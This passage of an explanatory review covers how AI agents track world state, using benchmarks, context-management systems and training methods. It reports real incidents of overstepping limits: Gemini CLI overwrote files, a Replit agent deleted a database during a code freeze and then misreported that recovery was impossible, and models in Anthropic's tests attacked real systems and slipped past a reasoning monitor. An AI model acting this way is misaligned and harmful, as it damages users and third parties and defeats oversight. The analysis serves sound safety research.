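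The formula helps separate failures of tracking from failures of judgment. An agent that treats the booking's failure as certain has a tracking problem, because its belief doesn't fit the evidence. An agent that correctly estimates a 43 percent chance that the booking exists, but books again without checking, has a judgment problem. An agent whose confirmed booking disappears without warning may have made no mistake, unless it had good reason to check again.

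### Operations that may not have taken effect

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in situations much like the timed-out booking. In 12 of its 24 tasks, the agent must make a change, such as issuing a refund or posting an invoice, and the first attempt returns a status such as "pending" with a message that the result is not yet confirmed. The researchers ran each task in two versions, one where the operation had taken effect and one where it had not. The reply was the same in both, but the agent could use another tool to check whether the operation had taken effect.

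Fifteen open models completed 70 of 180 runs when the replies were clear. With the ambiguous reply, they completed 67 of 180 if the operation had taken effect but only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. The agents received the ambiguous reply in 310 runs, and in most of them they neither checked the result nor tried again:

| What the agent did first after the reply | Operation took effect | Operation did not take effect |
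|---|---|---|
| Checked the state | 33 runs | 30 runs |
| Repeated the operation | 5 runs | 7 runs |
| Neither | 119 runs | 116 runs |

Among the runs with neither response, the agents reached the goal in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it hadn't. Most of these agents submitted their work as finished.

Those agents acted as if the operation had succeeded, but the records don't show what they believed. Someone who reads "processing" on a real website usually assumes that the order will go through. In the benchmark, the operation failed half the time, probably far more often than in most real services, so the results are better evidence of how rarely these agents check than of how often skipping a check does harm. Even so, an agent that expected success but was unsure should have checked, because it had been told that the result was unconfirmed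 and checking took little effort. The models were also fairly weak, but the two strongest, which completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, completed only 11 and 12 of 24 runs with ambiguous ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tested agents that were told when information had changed. In a second version of all 24 tasks, the agent started with outdated information, such as an old expense limit, and received an explicit correction when it first used that information. In most tasks, the tool call that triggered the correction still returned the old content, so the agent had to read it again. The models completed 129 of 360 tasks when they had the right information from the start, but only 97 when they began with outdated information. They failed 52 tasks that they had completed with the right information, and completed 20 that they had failed. Each version was run only once, so some of these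 changes are due to chance, but a notice clearly did not guarantee that the agents used the new information. The problem resembles the one with outdated notes about locks in the file task.

### Tools that change their behaviour

An agent also needs correct beliefs about what its tools do. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", and the agent must work out by trial and error what each one does. It then uses them to solve five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. To make this harder, a quarter of the tools exchange names between tasks ("mapping drift"), valid calls time out 15 percent of the time, and some tasks must be finished within ten actions of a certain command.

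These are the average shares of runs in which 15 models solved all five tasks:

| Condition | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool names | 93% |
| Meaningless names | 32% |
| Meaningless names and mapping drift | 23% |
| Meaningless names and timeouts | 26% |
| Meaningless names and time limits | 19% |
| All of these together | 3% |

About two thirds of the benchmark's headline fall from 93 to 3 percent comes from hiding the names. Once the names are hidden, drift alone lowers the average by only nine points. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every run with only drift or only timeouts, but none with all the difficulties together. The combination makes errors harder to interpret, because the agent has to decide whether a call failed by chance or because the tool has moved.

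Drift also left agents with stale beliefs. Claude Sonnet 5 called tools by outdated names an average of 2.3 times per task under drift, and 5.3 times when all the difficulties were present.

The agents could have recovered more efficiently by using what they had already learned. When a tool does something unexpected, an agent can next try the tool that used to do it. Suppose that tool A read files, B listed users and C tested a connection, and that after the drift A tests connections, B reads files and C lists users. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and gets a connection test. C used to test connections, so the agent calls C, which now lists users. B used to list users, so the agent calls B, which reads the file.

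When seven tools exchange names, this method takes at most six extra calls to find a tool. Toh and colleagues calculate an average of 4.25 extra calls per task, which would add about 17 actions over the four changes in a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful runs grew from 81 actions to 152. The comparison is a little unfair, because the method works reliably only if the agent has already identified every tool, and Gemini had successfully used only about 21 of the 28 by the end of the first task. Still, neither Gemini nor Claude Sonnet 5 consistently found the method. Both could notice that a tool had changed, so their difficulty was mainly in working out what else the change implied.

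An agent can safely retry after a timeout in this benchmark, unlike in the booking example, because the hidden tools only look things up. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72 percent of the calls that timed out, and GPT-OSS 20B repeated none. An agent that learned always to retry would do well on this benchmark, but it would sometimes book two train seats when a booking call timed out.

### Finding out what went wrong

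ToolBench-X, which Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, introduced, covers a wider range of unreliable tools. It has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five faults and at least one way to reach the correct answer despite it. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 percent. The averages over all 12 models differ greatly by fault:

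| Fault | Example | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The request gets garbled on the way to the tool | A wrapper program drops one of the inputs | 26% |
| Sources disagree | Two tools return conflicting or incomplete evidence | 32% |
| The tool fails while running | A service times out | 33% |
| The documentation is out of date | A field has a new name or unit | 42% |
| The result has an unexpected form | A number arrives with a unit attached | 58% |

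The faults that were easiest to handle tend to be visible in the result. But when the wrapper around a tool drops an input, the tool may return a plausible answer to a different question, so the agent has to suspect an error before it can look for the cause.

To find out what the agents lacked, Tian and colleagues let five models retry the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised the models' overall accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84 percent with hints but only 52 percent with extra rounds. The models could therefore often work around a fault once they knew about it, so their main weakness was diagnosis. They got both kinds of help only after the researchers had established that an answer was wrong. An agent in real use usually gets no such signal and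 would first have to suspect that its result was wrong.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

An agent can lack a fact it needs even when everything it believes is true. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they change anything. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before refunding it, the agent should confirm that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and should check its amount. Reading the same amount on another charge doesn't count as checking this one.

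The benchmark has 656 cases. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in two agent programs. In cases that called for a single action, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37 to 67 percent of the runs in which they acted at all. When agents waited until they had all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and program acted correctly at least 93 percent of the time. The benchmark's designers decided which facts an agent must check, so some of the early actions may have been reasonable guesses that turned out to be right.

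In an experiment on 43 of these cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer establish that the action was justified. Three of the models still acted in 20 to 23 cases each. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record. The researchers can't tell whether it always did so before acting, but many of these agents probably looked for the evidence, didn't find it and acted anyway, which is mostly a failure of judgment.

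The agents were more careful when the requester assured them that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the missing record. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

### Lost files and a deleted database

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files while reorganising them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move files there one after another, which reportedly overwrote all but one of them.

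The overwriting is plausible because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name, and each file moved this way may replace the one before. But this depends on the program that runs the command. According to Microsoft's documentation for PowerShell, a Windows command shell, when a single command moves several files to a missing folder, the first file takes the folder's name and PowerShell then reports an error because a file with that name already exists. The other files would not overwrite it. The AI Incident Database describes the record of Gupta's session as a PowerShell conversation, but an agent started from PowerShell can pass its commands to a different shell or move the files with separate commands.

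After the files had disappeared, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful (quoted in a discussion on frontpage, a copy of the forum Hacker News). Because the agent wrote this afterwards, it is a guess about the cause and not a record of what the agent believed when it ran the commands.

On any of these accounts, the agent's main mistake was in tracking. It recorded the intended result of a command as the actual result, and later commands relied on that record. It also showed poor judgment in not listing the folder's contents after the first move, since this would have taken one command and the agent might not have been able to restore the files it was handling.

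In another case that month, judgment seems to have mattered more. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent had instructions not to touch anything, so a false belief about the database would not by itself explain the deletion. But afterwards, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, the agent wrongly told its user that the data would be impossible to restore. The user tried anyway and got it back.

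### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

The most serious cases with detailed first-hand accounts come from Anthropic's security tests, in which four of its models had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

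Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three incidents in which models attacked real systems. The company attributed them mainly to operational failures and thought the models had attacked because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too simple. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were too willing to risk harm to complete the task.

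The belief formula shows why the original instructions only partly excuse the model's behavior. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the pieces are independent, its confidence should fall to about 50 percent after two and 9 percent after three. The chance of harming real people should affect what it does long before its confidence falls that far.

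Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Several times, it responded to signs that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work either way. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with clearer signs. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This is strong evidence that the main failure was poor judgment.

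Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic takes this as a sign of biased reasoning. But the copies did not see the earlier context, including the statement that everything was simulated, so even an unbiased reader would have reached different conclusions in the two situations. The experiment does show that the model could recognise signs that the system was real.

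Claude Opus 4.7 did recognise that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable over the network. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its false assumption that it had permission seems to have contributed to its behaviour. It was still reckless to attack a real company without checking that assumption.

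The third model, an internal research system, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack at once. In most of Anthropic's reruns, however, the model continued the attack, so the original run is weak evidence that it shows good judgment after a tracking failure.

An agent's mistaken or biased beliefs about its environment can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

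## What keeps an agent's picture of the world correct when its history is cut?

An agent can also lose track of the world because the program that runs it deletes facts the agent once had. Long tasks make some deletion hard to avoid. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the prompt contains 200,000 tokens by step 100, and the model has received about 10 million tokens in total. Reusing saved results reduces the computation, but it doesn't enlarge the context window, and models also become less accurate as histories grow. Agent programs therefore use context management: they summarise, select or delete parts of the history so that a long task fits.

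### What a summary can lose

Suppose an agent is updating a company's server, and its history includes these results:

| Step | What the agent read |
|---|---|
| 4 | Copied all customer records to /tmp/customers.sql |
| 9 | Notice: this server empties /tmp whenever it restarts |
| 17 | Deleted the old customer database |
| 23 | Installed the update. Restart the server to finish |

The program then replaces the log with a summary: "The customer records are in /tmp/customers.sql. The old database is gone and the update is installed. Next: restart the server, then load the records into the new database." Every statement about the past is true, but restarting the server will destroy the only copy of the records. An agent that could still see step 9 would have a reason to move the file first. The notice looked like routine housekeeping when it arrived, and whoever writes a summary has to guess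 which facts later steps will need.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, compared several ways of shortening a history. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, worked on tasks in everyday apps, office software and telecom customer support. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| What the model sees of its history | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
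| Everything | 62% |
| The latest five actions and their results | 59% |
| The latest step and four steps retrieved by similarity | 41% |
| A version with about 70 percent of the tokens removed | 55% |
| Summaries written by a language model | 64% |
| Tool results cut down to what the model is looking for | 69% |
| CarryOn's short note and selected fragments | 76% |

Retrieval did worst, perhaps because the fact an agent needs often doesn't resemble what it is doing at the time. In one payment task, the agent found its coworkers' account details at step 9 and needed them at step 33, after it had topped up a balance.

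CarryOn has the model keep a very short note of what it has done, what remains and what comes next. A small separate network then picks fragments of the original results to show alongside the note. In 40 percent of runs, the network brought back a fragment it had left out at an earlier step. The note seems to matter more than the choice of fragments. On the everyday apps, removing the note lowered Claude's success rate from 79.8 to 66.1 percent, while showing the most recent fragments instead of the network's picks lowered it only to 76.2 percent. Each setting was run once on 168 tasks, so the smaller drop is a difference of six tasks and could be chance.

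### Is it enough to keep the plan?

If a program can keep only a few things, the agent's plan seems an obvious choice. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how long a plan continues to affect a model's activations. They had Llama-3.1-70B play ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, and asked it early in each game to write a step-by-step plan. They then gave the model the same actions and observations again, but without the request for a plan or the plan itself. Just before each action, they compared the activations from the two versions, $h_A$ and $h_B$:

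$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The contrast is 0 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a contrast of 0.4.

Over 80 games, the average contrast fell by a factor of 4.1, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, it fell by a factor of 5.6.

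This doesn't show that the model had stopped using its plan. Before the first action, one prompt ended with the plan and the other with an observation, so the activations at the last token would probably have differed whatever the plan said. Before the second action, both prompts ended with the same action and result. Both also included the reasoning the model had written while the plan was visible, and that reasoning could repeat parts of the plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast instead grew over time, to about 0.13.

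Mehta and Datta warn against treating a low contrast as permission to delete the plan, and they tested deletion separately. Llama-3.1-70B played 30 games five times under each of four rules:

| What the program kept | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| The full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| The instructions and the latest four messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The instructions, the latest four messages and the plan | 31 (20.7%) |
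| The instructions, the latest four messages and occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan did not make up for the lost history. A plan may include finding a mug and heating it, but not which cupboards the agent has already searched or whether it is now holding the mug. Mehta and Datta call this test descriptive because they could not calculate the uncertainty without the results for individual games, which no longer exist. The loss of 52 successful runs is still hard to attribute to chance, whereas the differences between the three shortened histories are small. The cut was also severe. In the CarryOn comparison, keeping only the latest five actions reduced performance by just three percentage points on average.

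Mehta and Datta recommend that programs preserve the wider state of the task, including the goal, its constraints, important tool results and unfinished subgoals. One way is to keep a state record, an explicit account of the current state that the agent or its program updates during the task.

### Who writes the record, and what checks it?

Four recent systems keep such a record in different ways:

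| System | Who writes the record | When it changes | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LedgerAgent | Ordinary code | After each successful tool call that reads data | Only the next reading of the same data |
| Agent-BRACE | A second language model, trained for the job | After every observation | A larger model, but only during training |
| FlowState | The model that acts | Whenever that model proposes a change | Code enforces rules for changes, and the model can open the original tool result |
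| PoS | The model that acts | After every observation | A separate call to the same model looks for contradictions |

A record is most dependable when code can write it. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record, called a ledger, for customer-service agents. When the agent looks up an order, code copies the result to a fixed place in the ledger, such as "orders.1234". The model cannot write there, so it cannot introduce a copying error. Before every reply, the program adds the whole ledger to the prompt.

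The ledger also lets a program check the agent's actions before they happen. Developers wrote 28 rules for these checks, including one that allows a customer to return only a delivered order. In one test, a customer demanded a refund for a cheap, uninsured airline ticket long after the 24-hour cancellation period had ended. The agent had looked up the reservation but still tried to cancel it. The program checked the attempted cancellation against the ledger and blocked it.

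But code can copy only what tools return in a predictable form. It can't record that a missing mug is probably in the kitchen, so the other three systems have a language model write the record.

In *Agent-BRACE*, the record is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The model that writes the list receives the goal, its previous list and the latest observation. The model that acts receives the goal, the new list and the latest observation, but not the history.

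The labels appear to help. When the researchers allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", average success fell from 79.3 to 65.3 percent with one base model and from 72.8 to 68.3 percent with another. But the labels are poor probabilities. The researchers converted each one to a number, such as 0.75 for "probable", and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared distance from the truth, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. Giving every claim a probability of one half would score 0.25, so the labels did worse than that even at the end, although the paper describes them as better. The conversion may be partly to blame, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. The acting model could still learn what each label usually means.

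In *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), each note can link to other notes and to the tool result behind it, so the model can return to the evidence. In their example, a user books hotel A for $200 and asks the agent to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. Much later, B's price drops to $160. The agent opens its old decision, follows the link to A's cancellation terms and finds an $80 fee. Switching would cost $240 in total, so it keeps A. A summary containing only "booked A, switch if B is cheaper" would have led to the wrong choice.

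The links help only if the model made a note. At each step, FlowState shows the model its notes and the latest tool result, and it saves an old result only if a note refers to that result. If the agent updating the server made no note of the warning about /tmp, FlowState would lose it as completely as a summary did.

PoS, the system in Luo and colleagues' *Beyond Memory*, adds to its estimate of the world a list of what the agent still needs to find out and a list of what it still needs to change. After each observation, the model drafts an update. A separate call to the same model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with the evidence. The model then revises the draft. PoS also monitors whether the lists are getting shorter. If the agent repeats itself without making progress, PoS instructs it to do something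 different.

### What the records gain and cost

The next table compares each system with the same base model without the record:

| System | Tasks | Success without the record | Success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LedgerAgent | Customer service | 58%, 57% and 49% (three models) | 62%, 62% and 56% | Longer prompts, and rules that developers must write for each business |
| Agent-BRACE | Text games | 58% and 74% (two models) | 73% and 79% | A second trained model and about five more steps per game |
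| FlowState | Airline and retail service | 66% | 80% | None in tokens, which fell by 41% |
| PoS | Finding faults in software systems | 24% | 39% | Five times as many tokens |

The models and tasks differ too much for the table to show which record is best. A single system's gains can also vary widely with the model or task. PoS raised success in ALFWorld from 63 to 89 percent with the weakest of its three models, but only from 93 to 97 percent with the strongest, which had less room to improve. FlowState gained less on MemoryArena, a set of tasks where later requests depend on earlier ones. Its success rate there rose by an average of 4.6 points, but it still completed fewer than 1 percent of the group travel tasks.

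LedgerAgent leaves the full history in the prompt, so its results don't show whether a ledger can replace deleted text. They do suggest that the ledger helps even without the rules. In the medical appointment tasks, which had no rules, success rose by 7.5 to 10 percentage points for the three models, though there were only 20 tasks, each run four times.

Most of the extra tokens PoS uses go to writing and auditing the record. The experiments did not compare PoS with an agent that keeps no record but uses five times its usual tokens to attempt each diagnosis several times and choose the most common answer. PoS did keep its advantage as tasks grew, however. On LOCA-bench, where the agent has to search increasingly large collections of data, PoS's success rate stayed roughly level between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens. At the longest setting, it was 11 to 16 points ahead of the best alternative.

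### Can training teach a model to track the state?

A record helps only if the model acts on it, and in the file task a correct table of the locks did not stop Qwen3-8B from moving locked files. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the same model. When a user asked for a service but left out a required detail, the model noticed the omission in 95 percent of its responses but asked for the detail in only 65 percent. In one case, it ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for the user's phone number, but then called the tool with an invented one.

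To train the model, Lu and colleagues made about 30,000 practice situations by editing recorded tasks. More than half were paired with a version that differed in one condition. For example, the user has given a phone number in only one version, so the agent should use the tool there and ask for the number in the other. Training rewarded the model for completing the task correctly.

It also got feedback on each token it wrote. A fixed copy of the original model calculated how likely that token $y_t$ was in the actual situation and in its partner, with a description of the right course of action in each:

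$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{actual situation}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{partner})$$

If a word has probability 0.6 in the actual situation and 0.3 in the partner situation, its score is log(0.6/0.3) = log 2, or about 0.69. Training raises the probability of such words and lowers the probability of words that fit the partner situation better, such as those in a claim that the user has already given the number.

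On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, training Qwen3-8B with rewards for outcomes alone raised its accuracy from 45.5 to 53.0 percent, and adding feedback on tokens raised it to 55.2 percent. The token feedback made a clearer difference to invented tool use. When no tool was available, the original model acted as if it had one 59.8 percent of the time. Training on outcomes alone raised this to 62.2 percent, while training with both lowered it to 56.1 percent.

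The training mostly taught the model to act on what it already noticed. It still spotted the missing detail about 95 percent of the time, but the share of those responses in which it asked for the detail rose from 69 to 83 percent. The practice situations were short, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that this kind of training keeps a large model on track through hundreds of steps.

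Rewards for outcomes can also fail to teach a network to track the state at all. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small recurrent networks to control machines whose state they could not see. One machine works like a light switch, and each input either flips it or does nothing. The network chooses about half of the inputs, and the rest are random. It sees every input but is rewarded only if the switch ends in its starting position.

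Allchin tested networks on 153 randomly generated machines. Networks of the same design could represent a machine's state when training gave them the correct answer at every step, but usually didn't when training gave them only the final reward. Linear probes failed to recover the state well for 86 of the 103 machines in which no input ever merges two states, and for 20 of the other 50. In the file task, a lock command merges the locked and unlocked states into one, but a toggle doesn't.

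A likely reason is that random inputs hide the effect of early choices. If a later random input flips the switch with probability one half, the final position is equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the network did earlier, so the reward carries almost no information about those early choices. Allchin proved a version of this for networks that don't react to later inputs, so the result may not fully explain how the trained networks failed.

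The networks rarely succeeded without representing the state. Of the 106 failures to represent it, only 2 came with at least 85 percent of the best possible reward, and the typical figure was 48 percent. In this study, networks trained on reward usually learned neither the task nor the state. A low reward doesn't show that a network failed to represent the state, though, because some other networks represented it and still chose badly.

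The network did much better when it could occasionally see the state. On a counter with five positions, it reached 90 percent of the best possible reward when one step in ten revealed the position. This supports training agents in environments where they can check the state rather than always infer it. Allchin also derived seven machines from real records of work such as purchasing and loan applications, and the networks learned all of them, so many office tasks may be easier than the random machines. A small trial with Qwen2.5 language models found no cases of high reward without the state.

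### What if the record is wrong?

A state record can make an error last longer. An agent that misreads one line of a long history may read it correctly next time, but once the error is in the record, the agent may copy it into every later update. In Song and Cai's experiments, written records usually became seriously inaccurate before the agent's first impossible action. FlowState's ethics statement warns that such a system could carry outdated or incorrect assumptions into later decisions. Agents may also need to discard what they once learned. In ScrambleToolBench, they kept calling tools by their old names after these had changed.

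Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that an unchecked record can be useless. They ran PoS on LOCA-bench with and without the audit of each update:

| Model | Full history, no record | Record without the audit | Record with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 44.6% | 56.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 70.9% |

Without the audit, the record did about as well as the plain history. Some of the audit's benefit may come from giving the model a second look at each problem. The audit also helped more on some tasks than on others. In a medical diagnosis test, removing it lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

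An audit of this kind compares the record with what the agent has read, so it cannot reveal a change that nobody reported. LedgerAgent's rules have the same limit. If a customer cancels an order through another channel, the ledger still lists it as active, and the program may approve a refund that it should block.

LedgerAgent's code also doesn't update the ledger after the agent's own actions until the agent looks up the result. This is a sensible precaution. Gemini CLI lost a user's files after it treated a failed command as a success, and a record that accepted only observed results would not have listed the missing folder. But after every successful change, the ledger is out of date until the agent looks up the result.

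Outdated entries may have hurt LedgerAgent in telecom support, where the simulated customer can also change settings. Success on single runs fell for all three models, from 91 to 77 percent, 80 to 76 percent and 82 to 75 percent. Uddin and colleagues did not test whether outdated entries caused this. In nearly all the remaining telecom failures, the agent never took a necessary action, which could have many explanations. But the ledger made two of the models more consistent, raising the share of tasks they solved in all four attempts.

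The obvious reply is to check the record against the world before any action that the agent can't undo. If the record is wrong with probability $q$, acting on the error would cost $L$, and checking costs $c$, a reliable check is worthwhile when

$$qL > c$$

Suppose an agent's record has a 2 percent chance of being wrong about which database is unused. If deleting the wrong one would waste 500 steps of work, acting without checking wastes an average of 10 steps, while checking takes one. If the agent is instead renaming a file, and a mistake takes 3 steps to undo, the same chance of error wastes an average of 0.06 steps, so the agent can go ahead without checking. Checking everything would be safest, but it would lose much of the benefit of having a record.

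Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Some databases guard against this by accepting a command only if the entry hasn't changed since the agent read it. Where a tool has no such feature, the program that enforces the rules could look up the relevant entry just before the action instead of relying on the ledger. For the airline ticket, that would take one extra tool call and wouldn't depend on the model to check.
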